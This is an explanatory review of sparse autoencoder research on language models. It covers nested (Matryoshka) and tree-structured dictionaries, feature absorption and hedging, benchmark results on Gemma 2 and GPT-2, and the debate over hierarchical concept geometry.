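The flat SAE absorbed its parent latents, as in the toy data of Chanin and colleagues. In the nested SAE, the parents kept firing and nearly every latent matched one true feature, with only small traces of others in its direction. The calculation above predicts this outcome, including the slight mixing. However, the conditions were favourable because the setup used two numbers that nobody knows for a language model. The number of latents equalled the number of true features, and the training procedure adjusted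 the sparsity penalty to reach the true average of 1.23 active features per input.

The second test used a small four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. To see how latents change with dictionary size, it used flat reference dictionaries with 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 latents, trained at three kinds of location in the model. The 300-latent dictionary had a latent for female words, which fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". The 1,000-latent dictionary had a similar latent that did not fire on "Lily", and it had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue".

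A nested dictionary with about 25,000 latents and the same L0 kept a general latent that fired on all these words, alongside specific ones for "Lily" and "Sue". This meets the persistence test, but it is one example, and the researchers picked it to illustrate absorption.

Bussmann and colleagues also built an interactive viewer that displays latents from the reference dictionaries as trees. It links a specific latent to a general one in a smaller dictionary if the cosine similarity of their activations, over the tokens where the specific latent fires, is above 0.6. The score also accounts for how strongly each latent can fire. For on-off activations of equal strength, 0.6 corresponds to an activation coverage of only 36%. Many latents passed this threshold with more than one parent, but the viewer displays only the closest, so the tidy branching is partly a display choice. Bussmann and colleagues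 warn against reading these trees as the full structure of the model.

### Results on Gemma 2 2B

The main experiment used activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B on 500 million tokens of text. Bussmann and colleagues trained nested dictionaries of 65,536 latents at five sparsity levels, with L0 from 20 to 320, and compared them with six flat designs. The flat dictionaries and most of the tests came from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a public suite for evaluating SAEs. All the dictionaries had the same data order and training settings, which makes the comparison unusually well controlled.

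The largest difference was in the first-letter test that Chanin and colleagues had designed to detect absorption. These are the results at an L0 of 40:

| Measure | Nested | Flat (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Average latents per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The nested dictionary therefore had a single latent for a typical letter, and that latent rarely missed words. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. But first letters are a favourable case, because there are only 26 of them and each applies to a large share of words. Their latents have a good chance of being in the first block, while the latents for individual words are in later blocks. We can't infer from this result how well nested training protects a parent feature that is itself fairly rare.

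The researchers probed the dictionaries on 35 tasks about professions, sentiment, languages, programming code and news. For each task, they chose the single latent that best separated two classes of text and trained a classifier on it. Nested dictionaries did better than BatchTopK at every sparsity level, and better than all the flat designs at low L0.

Two further tests measured how cleanly a researcher can erase a concept. In spurious correlation removal, a classifier learns to predict professions from biased data, such as data in which every nurse is a woman. The researchers then switch off the latents most related to gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. In targeted probe perturbation, they switch off the latents for one class and check whether this harms the classifier for that class but not the classifiers for other classes. The nested dictionaries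 clearly scored highest on both tests.

The nested dictionaries' latents were also less alike. On average, the cosine similarity between a latent and the one most similar to it in the same dictionary was lower than in the flat designs. Bussmann and colleagues then trained meta-SAEs, which Leask and colleagues had used to break down the Einstein latent, on the decoder directions of a separate pair of dictionaries with 36,864 latents. The meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the nested dictionary's directions and 55% in the flat one's. We would expect this drop if specific latents no longer contain their parents' directions. But 42% is still a lot, so the nested latents are not independent building blocks.

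Nested dictionaries also responded differently to size. In dictionaries with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, averaged over L0 values of 40, 80 and 160, the nested design improved or stayed level on almost every measure. Flat designs often got worse. Karvonen and colleagues give more detail for the range of L0 from 40 to 200:

| Measure | Flat designs as size grows | Nested design as size grows |
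|---|---|---|
| Absorption | worse | slightly worse |
| Spurious correlation removal | mostly worse | mostly better |
| Effect of reconstruction on the language model | better | better |
| Automated interpretability | better | better |

Larger dictionaries do worse at spurious correlation removal. Karvonen and colleagues considered whether this was only because researchers switch off the same number of latents in each dictionary, which is a smaller share of a larger one. The decline remained when they varied that number. They suspect that feature splitting and absorption cause it, which would also explain why nested dictionaries don't show the same decline. All sizes trained on the same amount of text, so the larger dictionaries used more computation but had fewer examples per latent.

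### How general are the early latents?

To study the individual prefixes, Bussmann and colleagues trained the nested dictionary of 36,864 latents with five prefixes and an overall L0 of 32. They reported how many latents were active in each prefix. Dividing by the size of each block gives an average firing rate:

| Prefix size | Active latents in prefix | Active latents in newest block | Average firing rate in newest block |
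|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 22 | 22 | 0.95% |
| 4,608 | 25 | 3 | 0.13% |
| 9,216 | 27 | 2 | 0.04% |
| 18,432 | 29 | 2 | 0.02% |
| 36,864 | 32 | 3 | 0.02% |

The first block has 6% of the latents but accounts for about two thirds of the activity. Its latents fire on average around 60 times as often as those in the last block, so the blocks are ordered at least from common to rare. Most of the drop in firing rate comes right after the first block, and the last two blocks differ only a little. The blocks therefore look more like one layer of common latents with a long tail of rarer ones than five equally distinct levels.

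A latent that fires often is not necessarily the parent of one that fires rarely. These frequencies would look much the same if the first block contained common features and the later blocks contained unrelated rare ones, so evidence that some latents are parents of others has to come from the first-letter test and from examples such as "Lily".

Each prefix can also be used as a dictionary on its own. Bussmann and colleagues compared the five prefixes with five flat dictionaries of the same sizes and L0. The flat dictionaries explained more variance at every size. Replacing the model's activations with their reconstructions also harmed its predictions less, although this gap narrowed for the longer prefixes. A prefix performs worse than a flat dictionary of its size because it shares its latents with the longer prefixes, so their errors also influence its weights.

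### What nesting costs

Avoiding absorption reduces explained variance somewhat, as with the two-percentage-point drop on Gemma. Training with five prefixes also took about 50% longer.

At higher L0, the language model predicted text about as well from nested reconstructions as from flat ones, even though the nested ones were less accurate. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that nested latents may capture more of what the model uses. But Karvonen and colleagues found that most SAE designs perform similarly when L0 is between 100 and 500, so closing the gap in this range is not unique to nesting.

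The researchers also tested variants of the design in shorter training runs of 200 million tokens. One variant weighted each prefix's error in proportion to the number of latents it added, so that the full dictionary counted for more. The model's predictions were then close to those with BatchTopK, but absorption and spurious correlation removal got worse. Using three prefixes instead of five had a similar effect. Using ten reduced absorption slightly more, but reconstructions and interpretability scores were clearly worse. Researchers can therefore move gradually between a flat dictionary and a strongly nested one, and no setting is best on every measure.

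Another variant prevented the errors of longer prefixes from changing the weights of earlier blocks, so each block learned only to correct what the previous ones had missed. Absorption fell at low L0, but probing, spurious correlation removal and the effect on the model's predictions got worse. The usual version therefore benefits from letting the errors of longer prefixes change the early latents.

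Nested training made no clear difference on models that play chess and Othello. These games are useful tests because we know what a model needs to represent, such as which piece is on which square. Up to an L0 of about 150, nested dictionaries recovered the board about as well as flat ones, and above that they did somewhat worse. Bussmann and colleagues point out that 150 active latents is a lot for the chess model, which has only 512 dimensions. The results may also reflect the test features, which are mostly positions on a board and have less of a parent-child structure than words do.

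### Later comparisons

SAEBench is the broadest comparison, covering more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Karvonen and colleagues found that nested dictionaries with L0 between 40 and 200 were best on five of eight measures: absorption, probing, the two erasure tests, and RAVEL. They reported an advantage of 30–40% on absorption and spurious correlation removal. RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact without disturbing related ones, for example making the model place Paris in Japan while it still associates the city with French.

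However, nested dictionaries were often no better than flat ones above an L0 of 200. On Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model, they had no advantage in spurious correlation removal, perhaps because small models represent concepts such as professions less clearly. SAEBench is not an independent replication, because Karvonen and Nanda helped write both papers.

Two of the five measures on which nested SAEs won have since come into doubt. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested several SAEBench measures by repeating them with different random seeds, following SAEs through training, and applying them to artificial data. With the top 500 latents switched off, scores on both erasure tests fell during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. With the top 10 switched off, the score for spurious correlation removal still fell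 for two of the four SAEs in one comparison, and both were flat SAEs. Part of the nested advantage on this test could therefore depend on how long the researchers trained the SAEs.

Random noise is a smaller problem for the comparison between nested and flat designs. On one Gemma Scope SAE, the score for spurious correlation removal with 10 latents was 0.174, and two single runs had to differ by 0.031 for the difference to be reliable. A 30% advantage would exceed that threshold, at about 0.05. Chanin's main objection is that the erasure tests may not measure quality at all, and he advises against using either.

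The evidence from the other measures is better. RAVEL's main score and single-latent probing were fairly stable across seeds. The most reliable measure in the audit was a newer probing test with 113 datasets, which distinguished well between nested and flat SAEs. Chanin did not audit the absorption measure because it is meant to detect one failure, not to measure overall quality.

Small differences between nested designs are much harder to trust. Chanin trained four nested variants that differed only in their number of levels, with three seeds each. The variants differed reliably on only seven of 34 measures, four of which concerned reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best with each seed. The differences between fixed and random prefixes are similarly small, so the choice between them remains largely open.

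In artificial data, the true features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generated activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. They placed 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, in which a child could appear only when its parent did, and siblings never appeared together. They trained five SAE designs with 4,096 latents each, using L0 values from 15 to 45 and five seeds per setting.

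Nested SAEs explained less variance than other designs, but their latents matched the true features best, both in direction and in when they fired. The pattern was the same on Gemma, but here the researchers could compare the latents with known features. Performance fell at low L0, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute to dead latents rather than to the nested design itself. No design recovered the features perfectly.

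This is good evidence that nested training helps when strict hierarchies exist. It can't show that language models contain such hierarchies, because about two thirds of the artificial features were designed to belong to trees.

### Nested training in released dictionaries

Nested training is now common in new SAEs. *Mind the Tail* (2026) applies it to DINOv3, an image model, using ten prefixes in each of three SAE designs. It averages the prefix errors instead of adding them, which gives any sparsity penalty more relative weight.

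Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for Gemma 3, also uses nested training. In the technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) combine it with JumpReLU and a penalty that steers L0 towards a chosen target. In the post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team gives reduced absorption as the reason for using "a version of Matryoshka loss". The order in these dictionaries therefore comes partly from training.

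The order is visible in how often the latents fire. In SAEs for the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, McDougall and colleagues found that early latents fired much more often than later ones, but not in strict order of frequency. This fits the loss, in which a latent's contribution depends on how often it fires and how much error it removes each time.

The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs also have a penalty on latents that fire very often. An aggressive version of it eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. The penalty therefore discourages the most general latents, even though nested training makes room for general ones. For example, it would count against a single latent for a property present on 20% of tokens, however useful that latent was for reconstruction. The top of the order in these dictionaries thus depends on the chosen frequency penalty as well as the nested loss.

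Google DeepMind announced that the Matryoshka technique helps SAEs find more useful concepts and "resolves certain flaws discovered in Gemma Scope". McDougall and colleagues are more cautious in the technical paper. They evaluate reconstruction, firing frequency and automated interpretability, but not absorption. They list feature splitting among the open problems for users of the new SAEs to study, and ask whether nested training helps to resolve it.

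## What do dictionaries with a built-in tree assume, and what do they find?

Nested training puts general latents before specific ones, but it doesn't record which early latent is the parent of which later one. Researchers have to compare latents after training to find out, for example, whether a comma latent belongs under a punctuation latent. Several newer designs build these links into the dictionary. They assume that the network represents general and specific concepts in some regular way, and much of the support for that assumption comes from a geometric result about the last layer of language models.

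### Parents and refinements at right angles

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studies the step where a model chooses its next token. The model has a fixed vector, called an unembedding vector, for every token in its vocabulary. It scores each token by taking the dot product of that vector with the final activation vector, then turns the scores into probabilities. Adding a vector to the final activation therefore raises the score of every token whose unembedding vector has a positive dot product with the added vector.

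Suppose there is a vector for "animal". Adding it should make animal words more likely, but it should not change the balance between mammals and birds. If it did, it would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". So every animal word must have the same dot product with the animal vector, and every other word must have a dot product of zero. Park and colleagues use the shared value to give the vector a length as well as a direction, and then prove that

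animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

The mammal vector is the animal vector plus a refinement perpendicular to it. For example, let "animal" be (1, 0, 0), "mammal" (1, 1, 0) and "bird" (1, 0, 1). The refinements, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), are both perpendicular to "animal". The difference between "bird" and "mammal" is also perpendicular to "animal", so moving from one to the other doesn't change the animal component.

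We assumed this same arrangement for punctuation, where a comma contributes a + b. The mammal vector corresponds to a + b and its refinement to b. Park and colleagues point out that the full vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" overlap heavily, so an SAE's dictionary may separate them poorly, but it could separate "animal" and the refinements cleanly.

To test the theory, they used WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. They took the 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a predecessor of Gemma 2 2B. They whitened the unembedding vectors, rescaling them so that they varied equally in every direction. They then estimated a vector for each category from 70% of its words and projected the remaining 30% onto it. The theory predicts a value of 1 for words in the category and 0 for other words, and the average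 projections were close to these values. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out category words also projected to near 0, so the real vectors reflect something that a category's words share.

Across the noun hierarchy, parents were also nearly at right angles to their children's refinements, with cosine similarities close to 0. Results were similar for Llama 3 8B.

Park and colleagues also added the difference between "animal" and "plant" to the final activation. On average, this raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 and lowered the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only 0.06. But the reptile-mammal change had a standard deviation of 1.2 across pairs of words, and a shift of 1.2 more than triples the odds of one word over another. The test also adds little independent evidence, because the change in log-odds depends only on the unembedding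 vectors and is the same for any text.

### The objection from nonsense categories

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critical response posted on the forum LessWrong, reran the code from *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts* in three tests and found the same right angles each time. The first two tests used categories that should not form a hierarchy. One used emotions, including opposites such as joy and sadness, and the other used five nonsense categories, each made of around a hundred unrelated things. The third test kept the animal categories but replaced the trained unembeddings with random ones.

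The post gives two reasons. First, in a space of n dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√n. Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions, so a typical value is about 0.02, and almost any two unrelated vectors look perpendicular. Second, whitening strengthens the effect by pushing the word vectors as close to right angles with each other as possible.

An example from the post shows that the result holds even for arbitrary categories. It has six tokens, a to f, with perpendicular vectors of length 1. Tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", and a alone is a "lant". Under Park and colleagues' scaling, the blegg vector is the average of a, b and c, and the lant vector is a. (The post uses the sum, for which the result does not hold.) The dot product of "blegg" with "lant" is 1/3, and so is the dot product of "blegg" with itself. So "blegg" is perpendicular to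 "lant" minus "blegg" simply because every lant is a blegg.

Kiho Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and pointed to a revised version of the paper that added them. He rejected the emotions example because the plot was made without estimating a vector for joy. When he estimated both vectors, sadness had a cosine of 0.22 with joy and 0.68 with the difference between the two, so the right angle that the theory predicts for a parent and child did not appear.

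One new baseline replaced each parent with a randomly chosen category, and the cosine was then far from 0. The cosine is 0 only if the child's vector contains the parent's whole vector, which won't happen by chance with unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space. For example, if a random parent r and a child z are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between r and z − r is −0.71, because z − r contains r with a minus sign.

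A second baseline supported the objection. Park and colleagues shuffled the word vectors but kept the categories nested, and the right angles remained, as they do for bleggs and lants. So they ran a stricter test, drawing a separate random 70% of the words for each category so that a child's sample no longer lay wholly inside its parent's. The cosine moved to about −0.2 with the shuffled vectors but stayed near 0 with the real ones. The result for the real vectors makes sense if "wolf" resembles the other animal words, because the animal vector will then fit "wolf" even when the animal sample omits it.

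The objection therefore defeats the original evidence but not the revised test. That test supports the narrower claim that words in a WordNet category share a component that the category's subcategories also have. It doesn't show that WordNet's categories fit the model's representations better than other groupings do. A grouping such as "things found in a kitchen" might also pass, since its words appear in similar contexts too.

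*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the hierarchical geometry to the statistics of which words appear near one another. It predicts that the main directions of variation among word vectors will separate broad branches of a hierarchy first and finer ones later. This pattern appeared in word2vec, an older method for making word vectors, and in large language models. The paper concludes that the hierarchical geometry is real but does not need exactly perpendicular concept directions. A dictionary that requires perpendicular directions may therefore impose a stricter structure than the network has.

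The result is also hard to extend to SAEs, because Park and colleagues' whitening method works only at the final layer, while SAEs are usually applied to earlier layers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) adds that the method cannot handle names longer than one token, such as "Babe Ruth" in the category of baseball players, and proposes a way to study hierarchies in the middle layers.

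### Encoding one latent at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, turned the geometry into a design principle. They call a dictionary conditionally orthogonal if the directions of latents at different levels are perpendicular, while latents at the same level may overlap. Their design, MP-SAE, uses matching pursuit, an older method from signal processing. An ordinary encoder computes all activations at once, but this one works in rounds:

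1. Start with the whole activation vector as the residual, the part that still needs explaining.
2. Take the dot product of the residual with every latent's direction.
3. Pick the latent with the largest product and use that product as its activation.
4. Subtract the latent's contribution from the residual.
5. Repeat with what remains, up to a chosen number of rounds.

The earlier colour plane example shows what matching pursuit adds. For full red mixed with 0.8 of green, at (0.6, 0.69), the ordinary encoder gave red 0.6 and green only 0.3. Matching pursuit first picks red at 0.6, which leaves (0, 0.69) and doubles the dot product with green to 0.6. After two rounds the squared error is 0.12, compared with 0.21 for the ordinary encoder. Sometimes a latent becomes visible only after the encoder has subtracted another latent's contribution.

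After each round, the residual is perpendicular to the latent the encoder just picked, but not necessarily to earlier ones. In the example, the residual after the second round is (0.3, 0.17), which has a dot product of 0.3 with red, so a third round would pick red again. Costa and colleagues found that in trained dictionaries the residual was often nearly perpendicular to all earlier picks. The error never rises from one round to the next, so a user can run more rounds after training and get a more accurate description. In a TopK dictionary, by contrast, changing k after training often makes the description worse.

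Costa and colleagues tested MP-SAE on an artificial tree in which latents at the same level overlapped by a controlled amount. They compared the overlaps among the learned directions with the true ones. Of the designs tested, which included nested dictionaries, only MP-SAE preserved the structure both within and across levels. But the test favoured MP-SAE, because the data followed the definition that had inspired it.

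Matching pursuit also doesn't protect a parent from absorption. Suppose a dictionary has a punctuation latent and a comma refinement along perpendicular unit directions a and b, and an absorbed comma latent midway between them. For a comma, a + b, the first two have dot products of 1 and the absorbed latent has 1.41. The encoder picks the absorbed latent, which leaves nothing to explain, so the punctuation latent never fires. Because each round takes the best single match, the method favours specific latents that explain an input by themselves. It picks latents in order of how much they explain, which need not run from general to specific, and this order doesn't show which latents are parents of which.

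### Sub-dictionaries and learned links

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the hierarchy into the dictionary's structure. Kiho Park and Victor Veitch worked on both this design and the geometric theory. *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) describes a two-level version inspired by it, in which every top-level latent has its own small dictionary. The encoder keeps the k strongest top-level latents. For each of these, a separate encoder reads the same input and keeps the few strongest latents in that sub-dictionary. The reconstruction sums the contributions from both levels.

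A dictionary with 1,000 top-level latents and 16 sub-latents under each would have 17,000 latents. But if only eight top-level latents can be active, the encoders can skip the sub-latents under inactive ones and compute just 1,128 activations for each input, 1,000 at the top level and 128 below it.

This rule, called gating, means that a comma latent under a punctuation latent can never fire without it, which rules out full absorption of a parent latent by its own children. However, the punctuation latent could fire very weakly, just enough to open the sub-dictionary, while the comma latent supplied all of a + b. An ordinary reconstruction loss would not penalize this.

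Hill and colleagues applied their version to image models that had learned only broad concept labels. In a set of artificial kitchen scenes, they looked for ingredients such as apples at one level and variants such as red apples at the next. Final models trained on the discovered concepts predicted ingredients with an average score of 0.80 and variants with 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These averages leave out concepts for which no discovered latent had scored above 0.7, but most variants passed that threshold in every run.

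In the designs so far, the tree is fixed in advance and every parent has the same number of children. In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) instead learn the parent-child links between latents while training a series of SAEs together. This lets the latents adapt to their links, whereas O'Neill and colleagues looked for links only after training, when the latents were already fixed and might not fit together. But Luo and colleagues justify their design partly by treating feature splitting as a sign that the model's own structure is hierarchical. Splitting is weak evidence for that, since a sparsity penalty also favors latents for combinations of independent features.

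### How Tree SAE assigns children

The most detailed of these designs is Tree SAE, by Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*. It combines gating with the nested loss and works as follows:

1. Divide the latents into levels, and give each latent one parent at any earlier level. A latent can also hang directly from a root that is always active.
2. Set a latent's activation to zero whenever its parent is inactive.
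3. Apply the nested loss, with the first level, the first two levels and so on as the prefixes.
4. Every few thousand steps, give new parents to latents that have stopped firing.

The last step is necessary because a latent whose parent rarely fires has little chance to learn. Cao and colleagues first add up the training loss on all inputs where a potential parent fires, which they call its capacity. They then assign child slots one by one, always to the parent with the most capacity per child. For example, if three parents have capacities of 12, 5 and 2 and there are four children to place, the first parent gets three, for 4 units each, the second gets one, and the third gets none. Only latents that have been inactive for more than 10 million tokens move, and a latent must fire at least once in 50,000 tokens to become a parent. Halfway through training, all latents that are still dead move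 to the root, where they can fire freely.

In a four-level dictionary, reassignment left almost no dead latents at any level. Without it, 8% of the latents in one level stayed dead. Cao and colleagues still list dead latents as a limitation of the design and suggest using a softer gate to address it.

The reassignment rule assigns a latent to a parent under which it could be useful, whether or not their meanings are related. A living latent keeps its parent and learns whatever reduces the error on inputs where that parent fires. A parent that fires often also tends to accumulate more loss, and therefore more children, whatever it represents.

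### False families

Researchers have mostly identified parents and children by activation coverage, which is how often the parent fires when the child does. Cao and colleagues show that this method can give badly wrong results even when coverage is 100%.

In one Tree SAE, a latent fires on 20% of tokens, and reading examples revealed no meaning for it. Its direction is close to the first principal component of the activations, the direction in which they vary most. Most of the rarer, interpretable latents fire only where this one does, so by coverage it is their parent.

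By chance, a latent's coverage of an unrelated latent is about equal to the share of tokens on which the first latent fires. This latent would therefore have about 20% coverage of unrelated latents, which exceeds the 16% that Bricken and colleagues effectively required. Chance doesn't explain perfect coverage, but the gate alone would explain it for latents that the tree had assigned to this parent.

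Weak activations, as well as high firing rates, can lead coverage to link unrelated latents. Another latent in a Tree SAE fires mainly on words about time, such as "today", "morning" and "weekdays". Coverage gives it three children. Two are special cases of time, including one for Monday, but the third fires on "Republican" and "Democrat", where the time latent is only weakly active. The coverage formula counts any activation above zero, so a faint and probably accidental response counts as much as a strong one.

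Cao and colleagues found the problem in a nested dictionary too, where a parent covered more than 98% of the firings of two latents but was related to only one of them. But in a flat TopK dictionary, all five of the high-coverage children they examined were related to their parent. High coverage is therefore evidence that two latents are related, but it isn't enough to establish it. The same caution applies to the parent-child pairs that Peng and colleagues found in text embeddings using firing patterns.

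The fix that Cao and colleagues propose is a second test, the reconstruction condition. Let d* be the direction of the child's concept, and let p and c be the decoder directions of the parent and child latents, all of length 1. The score of the pair is

S = min(d* · p, d* · c)

The score is high only if both latents help reconstruct the child's concept. For a comma, d* would lie midway between a and b, so a punctuation latent along a and a comma latent along b would each score 0.71. The time latent contributes little to the direction for political words, so that pair gets a low score. The dense latent also fails. For its ten children with the highest coverage, thousands of other latents had directions that matched the child's concept better.

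The reconstruction condition is not sufficient by itself either. A latent for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the direction of the Monday concept better than the time latent did, presumably because "Monday" also starts with "Mon". The reconstruction score alone would therefore have ranked it as the better parent. Both conditions are needed to find a parent that is broad enough (coverage) and relevant (reconstruction).

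One weakness of the condition is that d* comes from a linear probe, which Cao and colleagues train to distinguish tokens on which the child fires from all other tokens. In the punctuation example, the direction b alone separates them perfectly, because only commas have it. If the probe learned only b, the true parent would score 0 and fail the test. A probe trained on real data will probably pick up some of the parent's direction, but how much depends on the training method. The probe is also trained on the child latent's own firings, so it inherits any gaps that absorption has left in them.

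Comparing the parent and child directions with each other can't replace the probe. Among pairs with perfect coverage, the average absolute cosine similarity was 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in a flat one. Those values are close to the right angle between a parent and its refinement in Park and colleagues' theory, but also to the average of about 0.03 for two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The comparison therefore barely distinguishes a refinement from an unrelated latent.

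### How the designs compare

Cao and colleagues trained all their main dictionaries on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 latents and L0 targets from 32 to 80. They built Tree SAEs with two and four levels and gave the nested dictionaries the same levels, with almost the same number of active latents in each. The two designs also use the same kind of loss, so they differ mainly in gating and reassignment.

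| Measure | Tree SAE vs nested | Tree SAE vs flat TopK | MP-SAE vs flat TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption and splitting | similar | better | worse |
| Similarity between latents | slightly worse | better | worse |
| Reconstruction | better | better | better |
| Automated interpretability | similar | similar or slightly better | worse |

Matching pursuit reconstructs activations best but does worst on absorption, as we would expect from the comma example. In the table, Tree SAE's gates and links hardly improve absorption beyond what the nested loss achieves, so the nested loss seems to provide most of the protection. At a smaller size (6,144 latents), however, Tree SAE did better than the nested design on absorption and splitting.

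Tree SAE's clearest advantage is finding pairs that satisfy both conditions. Cao and colleagues sampled 100 parents from the more frequently active half of each dictionary and collected their children. A pair passed if both the parent and the child were among the five latents closest to the probe for the child's concept, and otherwise counted as an error. Tree SAEs had a substantially lower error rate than nested, flat and matching pursuit dictionaries. Within a Tree SAE, the built-in links were slightly more reliable than links found by coverage.

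The last comparison separates the effect of the dictionary from that of the search method. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers ignored the tree and searched by coverage, so Tree SAE seems to learn latents that pair up better, and the recorded links add a little more. But the same team designed the training method and the test, and both reward parents that help to reconstruct their children's inputs. Independent labels, such as the WordNet categories, would be a harder test. Even by the team's own test, some of the tree's links are errors, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

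They also offer a mathematical argument that gating and the nested loss together pull a parent towards its child's concept. The earlier level has to reconstruct the child's inputs without the child, and the reconstruction is better if the parent points partly towards that concept. But the argument considers only one parent and one child. A parent with hundreds of unrelated children can only point towards what their inputs have in common on average, which may be how a dense latent without a clear meaning ends up with many children.

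Some of the trees look sensible. In one, a general latent has a child for company names, which divides further. Children of the same parent fire together less than 3% of the time on average. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that siblings cover different cases, but the evidence is modest because most latents in a sparse dictionary rarely fire together anyway.

### One parent per latent

A Tree SAE returns a tree whatever the network contains. Every latent either has exactly one parent, without which it cannot fire, or is attached directly to the root. The design therefore guarantees that firing patterns show refinement within the assigned pairs, so finding it there tells us nothing about GPT-2. The informative results are those the design does not guarantee, such as the share of links in which the parent also matches the child's concept. A useful control, like Park and colleagues' shuffled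 words, would be a dictionary with randomly assigned, frozen parents. If it reconstructed activations almost as well and had almost as many valid pairs, we would learn little about the network from the particular tree.

Features with several parents fit these designs poorly. The parts of the Einstein latent in GPT-2 included scientists, famous people and Germany, but in a Tree SAE such a latent could have only one of them as its parent. If that parent were the scientist latent, the Einstein latent could not fire on mentions of Einstein where the scientist latent did not, and the dictionary would need a second Einstein latent elsewhere to cover those cases. The latents for famous people and Germany could still fire alongside it, so the description might remain accurate, but the tree would not show their relationship to the Einstein latent.

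Sub-dictionaries have a similar problem with properties that many parents share. If "red" sits below "apple", the dictionary needs another "red" latent below "tomato" and another below "car". As with feature composition, it then needs a latent for every combination of object and colour. Keeping colours at the top level avoids the duplication, but then "red apple" is a combination of two general latents and not a child of either.

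A structure that lets a latent have several parents would suit such cases more naturally. It would also be easier to satisfy by accident, because each additional link allowed gives a dense or faintly active latent another chance to qualify as a parent. Coverage already produces links of this kind in flat dictionaries, and the false families show that many of them would need checking.

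## Is the nested order found in the network or imposed by the training objective?

A nested dictionary always produces an order, just as a Tree SAE always produces a tree, because putting some latents in the first prefix lowers the training loss more than putting others there. The order would pass the robustness test if it stayed the same when researchers changed the random seed, the prefix sizes or the prefix weights, since none of these is a property of the network.

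### What the loss puts first

The nested loss favours the latents that remove the most squared error, which are usually but not always the general ones. Suppose a latent's decoder direction has length 1 and, when it fires, its activation is the dot product of the input and that direction. Adding the latent to an empty dictionary then lowers the average squared error by its average squared activation over all inputs, counting zero where it doesn't fire.

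Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, sorted the latents of a trained flat dictionary by how often they fired and, separately, by their mean squared activation, then kept only the first part of each list. Sorting by mean squared activation gave a more accurate reconstruction than sorting by frequency at every length.

The punctuation example shows what this means for a general latent. Punctuation marks make up 10% of tokens and commas 2%, with perpendicular unit directions a and b. Suppose the first prefix has a single latent, with no bias and no sparsity penalty, and its direction leans by an angle θ from a towards b. The squared error is then sin²θ on other punctuation and 1 − sin 2θ on commas, so the average is

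error = 0.08 sin²θ + 0.02(1 − sin 2θ)

For a small angle θ, the first term grows with the square of θ, while the second falls in proportion to θ. Leaning slightly therefore always lowers the average error. The best angle is about 13 degrees, which reduces it from 0.020 to 0.015. At that angle, the error on commas falls from 1 to 0.55, while the error on other punctuation rises from 0 to 0.05.

A stronger child pulls the latent further. If a fraction q of the parent's occurrences include the child, and the child has strength s, the best angle satisfies

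tan 2θ = 2qs / (1 − qs²)

Here q is 0.2. If the comma feature has strength 4 instead of 1, the best direction leans about 72 degrees toward it, so the supposedly general latent mostly represents the comma feature. It still fires on every punctuation mark, but about 13 times as strongly on commas as on the rest. Someone reading its strongest examples would call it a comma latent, and a threshold on weak activations could set it to zero on all other punctuation. The two features contribute equally when the comma feature's strength, s, is √5, or about 2.2. Above that, the first latent mostly represents the more specific feature, even though the general one is five times as common.

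### Feature hedging

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gave this tendency its name. A dictionary too small to give two correlated features their own latents mixes them into one latent, because reconstructing both imperfectly leaves less squared error than reconstructing only one.

They trained SAEs with a single latent on two features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. In the hierarchical case, the parent was present on 25% of inputs and the child on a fifth of those, the same ratio as for punctuation and commas. The trained latent's cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its similarity with the parent, so it leaned roughly 14 degrees from the parent toward the child, very close to the angle we calculated.

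The features don't have to be parent and child for this to happen:

| Second feature | What the single latent learned | Does a stronger L1 penalty help? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | The first feature only | Not needed |
| Child of the first | The first plus some of the second | No |
| Positively correlated | The first plus some of the second | Yes, if the correlation is weak enough |
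| Negatively correlated | The first minus some of the second | No |

The sparsity penalty helps only when including part of another feature makes a latent fire more often. A parent latent already fires wherever the child feature is present, so including part of the child does not increase L0. With two latents, the SAE recovered both the positively and negatively correlated features correctly, even with a weak penalty.

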